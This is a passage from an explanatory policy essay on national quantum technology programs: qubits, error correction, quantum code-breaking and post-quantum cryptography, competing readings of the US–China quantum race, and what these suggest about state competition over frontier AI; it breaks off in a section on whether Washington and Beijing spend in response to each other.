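# What National Quantum Programs Reveal About State Competition over Frontier AI

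## Quantum technology, national programs and the comparison with AI

Quantum technology is a family of computers, communication links and sensors that work by controlling single atoms, electrons or particles of light. Lasers and transistors also depend on quantum physics, but they use the behavior of huge numbers of particles at once. Most of the newer devices are still in laboratories or early trials, but since the 2010s the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and many other governments have treated them as strategically important. These governments hope for better medicines, materials and navigation. They also fear a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption that protects banks, armies and the internet, though none is publicly known to exist.

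A government's quantum program is its organized funding and policy for quantum technology. These programs are a recent example of states competing over a computing technology before anyone knows what it will deliver. Governments now compete over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the quantum example may help predict what they will do. Whether it helps depends on details, some of them technical.

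### Qubits and errors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. Measuring the qubit ends the superposition and gives either 0 or 1. Fully describing 10 qubits takes 1,024 numbers, and describing 20 takes more than a million.

A measurement returns a single outcome, so a quantum computer can't try every answer at once and pick the right one. Useful quantum algorithms make the possibilities interfere with one another, as waves do, so that wrong answers tend to cancel and right ones grow more likely. Programmers know how to arrange this for only some problems. In *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Krelina (2025) finds only a few algorithms with a clear and provable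 advantage over ordinary methods. He expects quantum processors to serve as specialized add-ons to ordinary computers.

Engineers make qubits from trapped ions, superconducting circuits, neutral atoms and other systems, all of which are fragile. Heat, vibration or a stray electromagnetic field can cause an error, and the most valuable calculations need billions of operations. Engineers cannot protect against errors by keeping backup copies, because it is physically impossible to copy an unknown quantum state.

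Quantum error correction gets around this by spreading one unit of information over many physical qubits. Measuring extra qubits reveals whether an error has occurred without revealing the information. An ordinary computer then identifies the error and triggers a correction, and this cycle repeats throughout the calculation. The protected unit is called a logical qubit and can require hundreds of physical qubits or more. The scheme works only if the physical qubits have low enough error rates; otherwise each added qubit introduces more errors than it helps to fix. In December 2024 Google reported a logical qubit that became more reliable as the company added physical qubits.

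Announcements of "logical qubits" are hard to compare. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, complain that the term now covers a wide range of demonstrations, many of them far from what long calculations need. The company QuEra demonstrated a processor with 48 logical qubits, but according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), the machine only detected errors, and the researchers discarded the faulty runs. That works for short programs, but nearly every run of a long program contains an error, so few runs are left. Troyer and colleagues would reserve their stricter label for qubits that undergo repeated correction, support every kind of operation and have a credible path to hundreds or thousands of copies. Their complaint is sound, although two of the three work at Microsoft, which is developing its own quantum computers, so they are not neutral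 about how strict the definition should be.

The best recent measurement of the whole field is in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026). The team ran random test programs of growing size on leading machines and scored each machine by the largest program it completed successfully. Google's Willow scored 216, an IBM machine 204 and Quantinuum's Helios-1 1,504. Recognized useful problems, such as factoring a standard encryption key, need scores about five orders of magnitude higher. When the team repeated the test on Helios-1 with error-corrected logical qubits, the score fell to 40, because correction uses up most of a small machine's capacity. But uncorrected qubits do not look like a practical route to useful problems. Even if they kept improving at their past rate, which the team doubts, they would not get there until 2050 to 2070.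 Developers are therefore pursuing error correction, which scores lower today but should improve much faster, and there are signs that it is improving. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios and the suggestion that reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than people had thought.

### Computing, communication and sensing

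Quantum computing promises the largest rewards of any branch of quantum technology but has the fewest practical results. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025), written for the US Congress, cites a benchmark that Google's Willow chip finished in under five minutes and that would take the fastest supercomputer ten septillion years. Krelina, writing a few months earlier, found no practical application in which quantum computers beat ordinary ones. Both statements can be true because the benchmark is an artificial task that suits quantum machines. Such estimates can also prove wrong. In 2019 Google claimed a similar result on a problem that it said would take a supercomputer 10,000 years, but other researchers later showed that ordinary machines could solve it in days. Technology hype is talk about a technology's future that goes beyond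 the evidence but still influences funding and policy.

Quantum communication sends information as quantum states of light, through optical fiber or by satellite. It is already in use, most extensively in China, where a network of more than 10,000 kilometers linked 80 cities by August 2025. Fiber absorbs light, and amplifying a quantum signal corrupts it, so the line from Beijing to Shanghai passes through 32 relay stations that decrypt the keys and encrypt them again. Anyone who controls a station can read what passes through it. Devices that would remove this weakness are still in development.

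Sensing is closest to wide military use. Atomic clocks and hospital MRI scanners already rely on quantum effects, and newer instruments measure gravity, motion and magnetic fields with great precision. Matching magnetic readings to a map of the Earth's field allows navigation without GPS, which the company Q-CTRL tested on the ground and in the air in 2025. The remaining obstacles are largely size, weight, power and cost. Sensing has also been hyped. Krelina dismisses a prediction, made by some analysts a few years ago, that quantum sensors on satellites would make the oceans transparent and expose nuclear-armed submarines. In theoretical models, such sensors have a range of about 10 kilometers even under ideal conditions.

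All three branches are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or intelligence uses. A magnetometer, for example, can help diagnose epilepsy or find a submarine.

### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Public-key encryption lets two parties who have never met set up a secret over an open line. In RSA, the best-known version, the recipient publishes a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use the published number to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes. Multiplying primes is easy, but no ordinary computer using known methods can recover them from a product as large as those RSA uses.

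In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way around the difficulty. A toy case, factoring 15, shows how it works:

1. Pick a smaller number that shares no factor with 15, say 7.
2. Multiply 7 by itself repeatedly and note the remainder after dividing by 15 each time. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has a length of four.
3. Because the fourth remainder is 1, 15 must divide 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50.
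4. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must contain one of its primes. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with it is 5.

An ordinary computer handles every step quickly except the second, because the pattern can be extremely long for a number of the size used in RSA. A quantum computer can put all the exponents into superposition, calculate the remainders together and use interference to find the length of the pattern. If the first choice of number fails, the user tries another. A variant of the method breaks Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve encryption, the other public-key systems in common use.

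Symmetric encryption, in which both sides use the same key, is much safer against quantum computers, and longer keys can offset the advantage an attacker would gain from one. But the two sides often use a public-key system to agree on that key. An eavesdropper who recorded the whole exchange could use a quantum computer to break the key agreement, recover the key and read the rest.

A code-breaking quantum computer, which specialists call "cryptographically relevant", is one large and reliable enough to do this to real keys. Present secrets are at risk even before such a machine exists, because a spy service can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until it can be decrypted. No later improvement in encryption will protect the copy. A message recorded in 2026 that has to stay secret for 25 years is at risk from any code-breaking machine that arrives before 2051. Krelina writes that adversaries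 may already be collecting such data, while the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission states as fact that China and others are doing so. Outsiders can hardly check, because copying leaves few traces.

The two defenses are post-quantum cryptography and quantum key distribution. Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable mathematics with problems that should be hard for both quantum and ordinary computers. It runs on existing equipment, and the US standards agency NIST published its first three finished standards for it in 2024, but nobody has proved that the new problems are hard. Quantum key distribution relies on physics instead. The sender encodes a key in single particles of light, and an eavesdropper who measures them disturbs them. The two sides compare a sample of their results and discard the key if they find too many errors. This requires special hardware and dedicated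 links, and the two sides still need another way to prove who they are. Krelina treats post-quantum cryptography as the baseline for everyone and quantum key distribution as an extra layer for a few very sensitive connections.

### When the main programs began

- China started its 863 and 973 research plans in 1986 and 1997 and later brought quantum information into the first of them. Its scientists opened a quantum key distribution network in the city of Hefei in 2008, and the five-year plan for 2016–2020 made quantum communication and computing a national "mega project".
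- Britain announced its program in autumn 2013 and started its research hubs in December 2014, according to CRDS (2023), a Japanese research-policy center.
- The European Union announced its Quantum Flagship in 2016 and launched it in October 2018, as the news service Science|Business reported in *EU launches €1B quantum megaproject* (2018).
- The United States published a national policy framework in 2016. The president signed the National Quantum Initiative Act on December 21, 2018, after a nearly unanimous vote in Congress, as Raymer (2019) recounts.
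- Most other states came later. Krelina counts one new national strategy a year from 2017 to 2020 and eight in 2023.

By November 2025, 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had formal quantum strategies, according to the OECD's *An Overview of National Strategies and Policies for Quantum Technologies* (2025). In several countries, substantial public money came years before the formal strategy, so the order in which countries announced their strategies is weak evidence of who was responding to whom.

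### Legal tools for guarding a lead

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a license before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The list might include a refrigerator that cools superconducting qubits. Officials consider the item, its destination, the buyer and the likely use, then approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

Under the US deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export to that person's home country. A laboratory may therefore need a license before showing a visiting researcher a controlled design. Permanent residents are exempt, and so is most basic research that scientists intend to publish.

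The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to foreign companies, laboratories and universities that the department considers a security concern. Exporters need a license to sell them even many items that would otherwise not require one, and the department usually denies the application.

Unlike export controls, security classification can stop scientists in the same country from discussing their work with one another. The government marks information as, for example, Secret or Top Secret, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. Classification mainly covers information that the government owns, pays for or controls, so much university and company research is not classified.

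### Frontier AI and the test of a precedent

Frontier AI models are the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies train them using enormous amounts of data and computing power, and the same model can write software, analyze documents or carry out a long task with little supervision. Last year's leading model may be ordinary today, so the set of models that count as frontier keeps changing.

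Quantum technology is easy to compare with AI because both are dual-use computing technologies that promise large rewards to whoever is first, and officials and commentators describe both as races. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission predicts that the country that achieves supremacy in quantum computing "(and AI)" will gain lasting advantages in intelligence and targeting. *Before Q-Day*, a commentary by Kop and Federici (2026), is subtitled "The Race to Quantum First". In June 2026 the US president signed two executive orders on quantum technology, one ordering a national effort toward a useful quantum computer and the other setting deadlines for quantum-resistant encryption (Kelley, 2026, *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing*).

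The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that because quantum technologies pose new problems, the first country to deploy them at scale will keep a durable lead. That doesn't follow, because solving a problem first may give others a solution to copy. Whether they can copy it depends on secrecy, skills and supplies. Code breaking is different because the first country to succeed could read its rivals' stored secrets before they knew, and would benefit even if they caught up soon afterward.

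Shared labels are thus a poor basis for prediction, because a precedent informs a later case only if the same causes operate in both. The OECD observes that long and uncertain timelines make quantum technology risky for private investors, which helps explain why governments pay for so much of it. Frontier AI has attracted vast private investment, so a pattern in public quantum spending need not reappear there. But if a quantum export control failed because the target country learned to make the part itself, the lesson would apply to any AI component that the same country could also learn to make.

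The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes the Chinese government as highly secretive about most of its quantum research but supportive of open systems in AI. China faces the same chief rival in both fields, so rivalry alone cannot explain its secrecy about quantum research.

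## Three readings of the quantum race

Analysts disagree about why governments fund quantum technology. Some see a race with a prize so large that their own country has to win it. Others think hype and mutual suspicion have created most of the race. Still others think most governments want to avoid depending on the winner, and doubt that they are trying to finish first. This section calls these views the race reading, the hype reading and the independence reading. One government can fit more than one of them, since it may exaggerate a real danger, or seek independence because it believes a rival is about to win.

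### The race reading

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a full case for racing in November 2025, in a recommendation to Congress and a longer staff paper. It argued first that the main prize is the espionage advantage a code-breaking quantum computer would give its owner.

The next claim is that whoever gets there first gains most of the benefits. The staff were sure the lead would last. The commissioners were more careful, writing in their recommendation that being first "could yield irreversible strategic consequences". They presumed that China is racing toward a code-breaking machine and is probably hiding its most advanced work. They also thought China could win, because the state has put its money and industrial coordination behind the effort. They concluded that Congress should adopt the goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, meaning a computing advantage in cryptography,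 drug discovery and materials science. Congress would fund laboratories, fabrication plants, fellowships and a new software institute.

The commissioners openly call their view of Chinese secrecy a presumption, and it is very hard to disprove because a lack of news from China fits it as well as news does. The best argument for it is that wrongly assuming a secret program exists wastes money, while wrongly assuming there is none may expose decades of secrets. That is a good reason to replace vulnerable encryption quickly, but a weaker reason to be first to build a quantum computer that can break it, because post-quantum cryptography is meant to protect new messages no matter who owns such a computer. The winner gains the chance to read other countries' old messages, and the U.S.-China Commission does not separate that gain from the need for defense.

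Kop and Federici, who use the same "Quantum First" slogan, add newer technical evidence. On March 30, 2026, two research teams published lower estimates of the machine needed to break public-key encryption. One team estimated that as few as 10,000 neutral-atom qubits might be enough. The other, from Google, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation, put the figure for elliptic-curve encryption below 500,000 superconducting qubits. Nobody has built either machine, but Google evidently takes the trend seriously, since days earlier it had set a 2029 deadline for moving its own products to quantum-resistant encryption.

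Kop and Federici argue that organizations have to start replacing their encryption long before anyone knows when a code-breaking machine will arrive, because replacement has usually taken a decade or more. They don't claim that such a machine is imminent. *Quantum Computing* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives them some support. It reports that most industry experts expect such a machine, possibly as soon as the 2030s, though their estimates vary widely. None of the 24 federal agencies that GAO reviewed had fully carried out the three practices it recommends for preparing.

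A newer American version of the argument changes what counts as winning the race. The Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy, a bipartisan group led by two senators and the head of a policy institute, published its first report on November 10, 2026. *The US wants its quantum lead to turn into factories* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commission defined primacy as being able to turn scientific advances into "sustained strategic advantage". The commission counted research, software and private investment as American strengths, but warned that China's strength in manufacturing and supply chains could erode them. It wants more factories, foundries and suppliers.

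This race is over an industrial lead, which a country builds over years, largely in view of its rivals, and can lose again, whereas a code-breaking machine could arrive suddenly and in secret. The Primacy commission's concern is also easier to check, because outsiders can count factories. Quantum Computing Report's *SCSP Launches Bipartisan Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy (CUSP)* lists executives from IBM, Google, IonQ and SandboxAQ as members, and all four companies could gain from the spending the commission recommends. Another expert commission, at the Washington think tank CSIS, wants the federal government to double its quantum funding to keep up with foreign competition.

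In China, the matching argument starts from the country's weakness. Guo Guangcan, one of China's first quantum physicists, went to the University of Toronto as a visiting scholar in the early 1980s and was stunned to find China 20 years behind the West. According to The Wire China, he and seven other Chinese scholars made a pact at a conference in New York to start quantum research at home. He returned in 1983 with boxes of photocopied papers, which he eventually turned into China's first textbook on quantum optics. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance in 2013, Guo quickly proposed quantum cryptography as an answer.

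Four years later Guo and a former student, Guo Guoping, founded the company Origin Quantum. They feared that Google and IBM would capture the market and that users would become too used to their products to switch easily, as had happened with Windows. A slogan on the company's wall calls for technological self-sufficiency and an end to foreign "chokepoints". After the United States put Origin Quantum on the Entity List in May 2024, the company added the listing to its social media profile as a badge of honor. Guo said American blockades would "only push our nation to accelerate quantum technologies".

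He reasons that foreign powers control things China needs and will use that control, so China must learn to make those things itself. Each new American restriction looks like proof. The same argument also helps to sell computers. Yangyang Cheng, a Yale fellow who studied at the university where Guo taught, told The Wire China that such rhetoric in China is partly a marketing strategy. Guo and the American commissioners agree that a contest is under way, and each treats the other side's precautions as evidence of it. This is the action-reaction pattern, in which one state does more because a rival has advanced or is believed to have advanced.

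### The hype reading

The security scholar Frank Smith has the most developed theory of how hype affects governments. His *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security* (2022) distinguishes a rational view of hype from a performative one. Roughly, on the rational view, hype is part of how people estimate what a technology will do, so better information should correct it. On the performative view, which Smith prefers, talking about a future technology is a way of acting on the world. It can raise money, win allies and change plans, whether or not the forecast comes true.

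Smith argues that hype about technology is common in national security, that audiences vary in how readily they accept it, that its content is familiar, and that its consequences are significant. He tests these claims on quantum technology and finds ample hype about quantum computers, communication and sensors. Acceptance among national security officials and experts varied with familiarity, and the hype appeared to lead to important decisions. That link is uncertain, because a government might have paid for the same research on a sober estimate of its value. Testing it would require a comparison with an equally promising technology that nobody had hyped.

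Smith compares hype with two established ideas from security studies. Threat inflation means making a danger look greater than the evidence supports. Securitization means persuading people that something threatens their survival, so that they accept measures they would normally reject, such as emergency powers. Both need a threat, whereas hype can work through promise alone, as when a navy pays for a quantum sensor because it might find submarines. Hype also concerns things that don't exist yet, which makes it harder to check than a claim about how many tanks an enemy has. Expectations about technology also tend to rise and fall in cycles, so hype that wins a program its budget can later make it lose support.

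*Quantum Technology Hype and National Security*, a Cato Institute video of a talk by Smith, acknowledges that hype can do some good. But it warns that hype also hides the gap between imagined and actual performance and distracts from duller changes that matter more.

Officials' language alone makes it hard to tell whether they are hyping a threat or describing one. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada noticed the language of quantum policy changing and suggested three possible causes: rivals may have made progress, the international conflicts that broke out between 2021 and 2023 may have had an effect, or a government with a tight budget may have found that spending on security attracts less criticism. The first two explanations fit the race reading and the third fits the hype reading. The researchers offer all three as questions for further study.

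*Quantum Technologies and Society* (Coenen, Grinbaum and colleagues, 2021) argues that talk of a race helps to produce one. It starts from the idea that the way people talk about a technology shapes their expectations, which in turn shape what they do. Stories about arms races and gold rushes therefore "not only describe but also prescribe" what happens. Its main example is the 2016 *Quantum Manifesto*, which officials from the European Commission, the Dutch economics ministry and Britain's innovation agency helped write. The *Quantum Manifesto* said that a worldwide race had started, that other regions were speeding up and that Europe could not afford to fall behind. Readers who believe this will ask for funding, and rivals who see that funding will have a new reason to believe in the race.

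Coenen and colleagues mostly leave that last step implicit. They analyze documents and don't measure whether race talk changed any budget, so they describe a plausible mechanism without showing how strong it is. Formal models of races usually take the prize and the competitors as given, and their argument is a useful reminder that people had to persuade one another of both. Coenen and colleagues also doubt that new vocabulary would help. Physicists had begun to replace "quantum supremacy" because of its political associations, but Coenen and colleagues predicted that "advantage" or "primacy" would carry the same competitive idea, and five years later an American commission had "primacy" in its name.

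Other skeptics come from the security world. Edward Parker, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, told The Wire China that every country exaggerates its progress, and that claims about quantum technology are easy to make because few people understand it. He thinks the technology has a decent chance of mattering as much as the internet and a decent chance of fizzling out. In the same article, Olivier Ezratty, who wrote a textbook on the field, blamed American consultants for much of the alarm about China and, by implication, for the often repeated estimate that it has committed $15.3 billion to quantum technology. The physicist Michael Biercuk, who runs a quantum company, complained in War on the Rocks that "flawed and false narratives" were spreading among national security specialists.

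Elsa Kania, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more concerned with suspicion. She argues that when governments treat a field as a security matter, scientists collaborate less, each side learns less about the other, and mistakes become more likely. She accepts that the countries are competing, but in Deloitte's *The impact of quantum technology on national security* she calls the competition "more of a marathon". Dominika Kunertova extends the argument beyond quantum technology. In the Belfer Center's *Busting Tech Hype* (2025), the outline of a research project that also covers AI, she suggests that "press-released" weapons, those that impress rivals before they work, may feed a spiral of insecurity.

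People who believe in the race concede part of this. Staff of the U.S.-China Commission warned that secrecy about Chinese research increases the risk of misjudging China's progress and intentions. The two camps differ over the remedy. The commissioners would respond to uncertainty by assuming the worst, and Kania's argument implies that this makes mistakes dangerous.

### Two code-breaking alarms

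Two Chinese papers, one from 2022 and one from 2024, show how a weak result can turn into an international scare.

In December 2022, researchers from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions announced a method that they thought could threaten RSA-2048, a common form of RSA whose published number is 2,048 bits long. They estimated it would need only 372 physical qubits, fewer than the 400-plus on a chip IBM already had.

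The team had built on a factoring method for ordinary computers by the German mathematician Claus Schnorr. It is one of a family of methods that search for remainders whose prime factors are all small. To factor 1,649, for example, such a method could square 41 and 43 and divide each result by 1,649. The remainders are 32 and 200, whose only prime factors are 2 and 5. Their product is 6,400, or 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 114, so 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194. The largest factor that 1,649 shares with 34 is 17, the largest it shares with 194 is 97, and 17 × 97 is 1,649.

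Such convenient remainders become very rare as the numbers grow. Schnorr turned the search for them into the geometry problem of finding the point in a many-dimensional grid closest to a given target. The Chinese team had an ordinary computer find a nearby point and used a quantum processor to look for a closer one. The number of qubits depends on the number of dimensions in the grid. By the team's formula, the qubit count is twice the length in bits of the number being factored, divided by the base-2 logarithm of that length. For RSA-2048, this gives 2 × 2,048 ÷ 11, or about 372.

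The researchers factored a 48-bit number using 10 qubits. An ordinary laptop can do the same almost instantly, so the result mattered only if the method would still work for much larger numbers. Schneier (2023), in *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer*, wrote that cryptographers used to receive supposed breakthroughs from outsiders several times a year and that the smart bet is always against them. His answer on whether this one was real was "Probably not. But it could be." He soon added that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had concluded it was not. Aaronson called the paper "one of the most actively misleading quantum computing papers" he had seen in 25 years. His objection was that the team had minimized the number of qubits but ignored the number of operations, and so had given no reason to think the calculation would ever finish.

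*Quantum and Classical Combinatorial Optimizations Applied to Lattice-Based Factorization* (2023) later found that neither Schnorr's method nor the proposed quantum versions work well enough to factor large numbers, so more qubits would not have made the approach work.

The second alarm came in October 2024. Researchers at Shanghai University had reported attacks on three encryption algorithms using a machine made by D-Wave, a Canadian company, and described them as the first practical attack of their kind run on "a real quantum computer". The South China Morning Post's headline was "Chinese scientists hack military grade encryption on quantum computer: paper". Other outlets followed. Dan Goodin of the technology site Ars Technica recalled that people panicked because code breaking suddenly seemed much closer than almost anyone had predicted.

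The reports mixed up two kinds of encryption. Fears about code-breaking quantum computers mainly concern public-key systems, but the Shanghai researchers worked on symmetric ciphers. They also used a D-Wave quantum annealer, a special-purpose device that searches for good solutions to optimization problems and can't run Shor's algorithm.

They achieved a modest result with it. A symmetric cipher scrambles a message in many repeated rounds, and analysts often test versions with fewer rounds for patterns that distinguish the output from random data. The researchers found such patterns in versions of up to nine rounds. According to The Wire China, ordinary computers can already do that, and the research did not show that quantum computers would do it better. David Jao, who studies post-quantum cryptography at the University of Waterloo, said the team had made a new lockpick without opening the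 lock. The South China Morning Post later removed the words "military grade" without announcing the change.

The two episodes support part of the hype reading. Each began with an inflated claim in a technical paper, and each spread because few readers could judge it and many already feared China. They also suggest that China was not close to breaking these codes, since a government that could read its rivals' secrets would be unlikely to let its scientists publish the method. But outside experts debunked both claims fairly quickly, and there is no sign that either changed a budget or a law. The false alarms are also weak evidence about whether the next claim will be true. Someone who ignored every announcement because of them would have missed the estimates of March 2026, which came from leading researchers and described machines that companies are trying to build.

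### The independence reading

The independence reading starts from the fact that most governments can't expect to win a quantum race. Schmidt, Artaud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Current and Future Directions for Responsible Quantum Technologies* that unequal investment could open a "quantum divide" between countries. A state on the wrong side of it would have to buy or borrow quantum technology on terms set by others. It would worry less about who won the race than about whether it could still get machines and spare parts in a crisis.

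European officials often call their goal technological sovereignty, which means being able to obtain and use important technologies without depending one-sidedly on a foreign state or company. A country can achieve this without making everything itself. It can buy from several suppliers, pool its efforts with allies, or become so good at making one component that other countries depend on it in return.

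President Emmanuel Macron's 2021 speech announcing France's quantum strategy fits this view fairly well. In Coenen and colleagues' translation, he acknowledged Chinese and American competition and said that France could be "among the top players in this battle", but he did not promise that it would finish first. The *Quantum Manifesto* is harder to place because it calls for Europe to take a leading role and also warns against being left behind. This language could be race talk, as in the hype reading, or fear of dependence, as in the independence reading. The work that European governments funded is better evidence than their rhetoric.

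Supply chains are the strongest evidence for this reading. André König, head of the market research company Global Quantum Intelligence, told The Wire China that no country, including China and the United States, can develop quantum technology alone, because the hardware, the algorithms and the supply chain are all too complex. The United States has the strongest research, but CNAS's *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026) found that it relies on foreign suppliers, some of them in China, and lacks manufacturing capacity at home. Some Chinese companies agree with König. Xiang Jingen, co-founder of the Shenzhen start-up SpinQ, says that "you cannot build a quantum computer behind closed doors", and his company has sold more of its small teaching computers to foreign universities than to Chinese ones.

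A government that fears being cut off can be hard to tell from one that wants to be first, since both may pay a domestic company to build a quantum computer. They should act differently when a trusted ally offers a better machine. A government that wants independence could accept it, provided the ally couldn't easily withdraw it, but one that wants to win would keep building its own. Guo's argument fits both descriptions, since he wants China to escape foreign chokepoints and to beat Google and IBM to the market.

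### What the readings predict for AI

If the race reading is right, the United States and China should treat frontier AI much as the commissioners want Congress to treat quantum computing. Each would help its companies stay ahead, deny the other important supplies, guard its best models more closely as they improve, and reject any limit that the other could secretly break. The United States has taken at least one step in this direction. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. In the Primacy commission's version of the argument, a country with the best models could still lose to one that is better at building and deploying AI systems.

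The hype reading can hold even if AI succeeds. A commentary from CNAS (2018) described both AI and quantum technology as fairly nascent, with a future impact that was nearly impossible to anticipate. AI has since spread into everyday work while quantum computers have mostly stayed in laboratories, so anyone who dismissed both as hype was badly wrong about AI. This doesn't contradict Smith's theory, which concerns the effects of talk, whether or not the talk is accurate. For AI, the theory predicts that money and fear will follow announcements more closely than measured abilities, and that governments will sometimes react to a rival's advance before anyone has checked it.

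The independence reading is most useful for predicting what countries other than the United States and China will do. Under this reading, they would pay for computing centers on their own soil, adapt models they can download and run themselves, and spread their purchases among suppliers. Few would try to train the world's best model, and most would accept being a step behind as long as no foreign government or company could cut off their access.

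These forecasts depend on five questions of fact, which the quantum record can help to answer.

| Question | Race reading | Hype reading | Independence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives budgets? | A rival's real progress | Announcements, forecasts and lobbying | Gaps in a country's own skills and supplies |
| Do export controls work? | They can delay a rival long enough to matter | They confirm the rival's suspicions and spur it on | They also push third countries to find other suppliers |
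| What protects a lead? | Closing off the most sensitive work | Openness, which brings in talent and corrects mistakes | Several reliable partners, plus a specialty that others need |
| Does secrecy grow? | Yes, as the technology becomes useful to armies | Yes, wherever fear grows, even without technical progress | Less in smaller states, which need foreign partners |
| Can rivals cooperate? | Only where neither gives up an advantage | Yes, if contact and checking can reduce suspicion | Yes, especially on standards and supplies |

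Budgets should be the easiest to study, because they have dates and amounts. A rise in funding after a debunked claim would support the hype reading, while a rise after a confirmed advance would fit the race reading better. Export controls are harder to judge. Guo is confident that China will replace whatever it can't buy, but that isn't evidence that it has done so. The useful measures are how long a replacement takes and how well it works.

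The camps divide less clearly on openness than the table suggests. Staff of the U.S.-China Commission count open scientific exchange among America's strengths, even though they see the contest as a race. Kop (2026), in *The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property & National Security*, thinks too much control discourages publication and new companies, while too little lets a country's most valuable abilities leak out, which take a long time to regain. He would deny access to a few especially dangerous areas and keep the rest more open, to avoid what he calls a self-defeating "Silicon Curtain".

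Growing secrecy alone would do little to distinguish the race reading from the hype reading, because both predict it. Its timing matters more. INSS's *Quantum Technologies Part Two*, from the US National Defense University, judges quantum computing too immature for immediate military use. If governments are already hiding large amounts of ordinary research on it, fear explains the secrecy better than military usefulness does, though they might also be preparing for a machine they expect later.

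Cooperation may depend on the answers to the other questions. Elias Huber, who has studied China's quantum sector at Peking University, told The Wire China that a complete split between the American and Chinese quantum industries would make it much harder to hold quantum talks like those on AI safety. Such a split would also leave the United States with little leverage, because China would no longer need anything from American suppliers.

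## Do Washington and Beijing spend in response to each other?

If one government spends because of the other, its budget should rise more than earlier trends would suggest after some event in the rival country. Officials should mention the event, and the money should fund a response to it. The best candidates are Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, China's launch of the quantum satellite Micius in 2016 and Google's announcement of "quantum supremacy" in 2019.

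### The Snowden disclosures and China's quantum networks

Snowden's revelations began in June 2013, and by November Guo Guangcan was promoting quantum cryptography as China's answer. Quantum technology then rose quickly among China's priorities, according to The Wire China. *Making Waves Quietly* (The Diplomat, 2024) notes that President Xi Jinping visited leading quantum researchers in 2013. China launched Micius, a satellite for quantum key distribution, in 2016 and opened its quantum communication line from Beijing to Shanghai in 2017.

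These projects fit the motive, but the spending figures are less helpful. In *An Assessment of the U.S. and Chinese Industrial Bases in Quantum Technology*, a RAND study sponsored by the Pentagon, Parker, Gonzales and colleagues (2022) took the most official numbers they could find from an article coauthored by Pan Jianwei, China's most prominent quantum physicist. According to the article, China spent about $30 million a year on quantum research in 2006–2010 and $98 million a year in 2011–2015. Spending roughly tripled, but the second period began two years before Snowden's disclosures, and the figures aren't broken down by year. For 2016–2020, when their effect should have been fully visible, the article gave a lower figure, $84 million a year as of November 2019.

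China had also chosen this direction before 2013. Hefei had a quantum network by 2008, and CIFAR's *A Quantum Revolution* (2021), a survey by a Canadian research institute, traces China's official support for quantum technology to the five-year plan for 2006–2010. Guo had started asking for money even earlier, and the government turned him down three times before giving him $3.42 million in 2001, half what he had requested.

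Snowden's disclosures gave Guo a much better argument for something he already wanted to build, and probably helped turn a research field into a national network. But China was reacting to American spying, and the United States had no national quantum network for China to match.

### A Chinese satellite and an American law

The president signed the National Quantum Initiative Act 28 months after China launched Micius in August 2016. The Act authorized up to $1.275 billion for the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and the standards agency NIST. An authorization permits a program and suggests how much it may cost, but Congress supplies the money through separate appropriations laws. Congress did provide money after this Act. CIFAR reports $579 million for quantum research in the 2020 budget year, and Parker and colleagues expected $710 million in 2021. They found that spending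 had been growing by about 20% a year, largely because of the Act.

There were many reasons for such a law besides Micius. The White House had published its policy framework in July 2016, a few weeks before the launch. IBM put a small quantum processor online that year for anyone to try, which made quantum computing look closer to the market. The European Union started its own billion-euro program two months before the president signed the Act. American physicists, including Michael Raymer, had lobbied for a national initiative and would have wanted one whatever China did.

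The Act also paid for little that resembled Micius. It led to research centers at national laboratories and universities, an industry consortium and a White House coordinating office. The United States stayed behind China in quantum communication, partly by choice. Parker and colleagues note that the National Security Agency and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had said publicly that quantum key distribution was not a priority for military use. Few American officials wanted a similar satellite, so if Micius influenced Congress, it did so as a sign of Chinese ambition.

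Americans were also hearing about a more alarming Chinese project. In 2017 Lin and Singer's *China is opening a new quantum research supercenter*, published in Popular Science, described a $10 billion laboratory in Hefei, and a US Air Force research institute posted the article on its site. In August 2018, four months before the Act became law, the commentator Arthur Herman repeated the $10 billion figure in a Forbes article headlined "At Last America Is Moving on Quantum". The figure was probably about ten times too high. It may not have changed any votes, because the bill had almost no opponents, but it was part of the public argument for spending more.

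### Google's result and China's turn to computing

Google announced in October 2019 that it had reached quantum supremacy, meaning that its quantum computer had done a task no ordinary computer could do in a reasonable time. A year later the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's central leadership body, held a session on quantum technology. According to Chen's *How China hopes to win the quantum technology race*, Xi compared the field to a stone placed early in a game of Go that seems irrelevant but later helps to win. He called for more investment, faster projects and secure supply chains.

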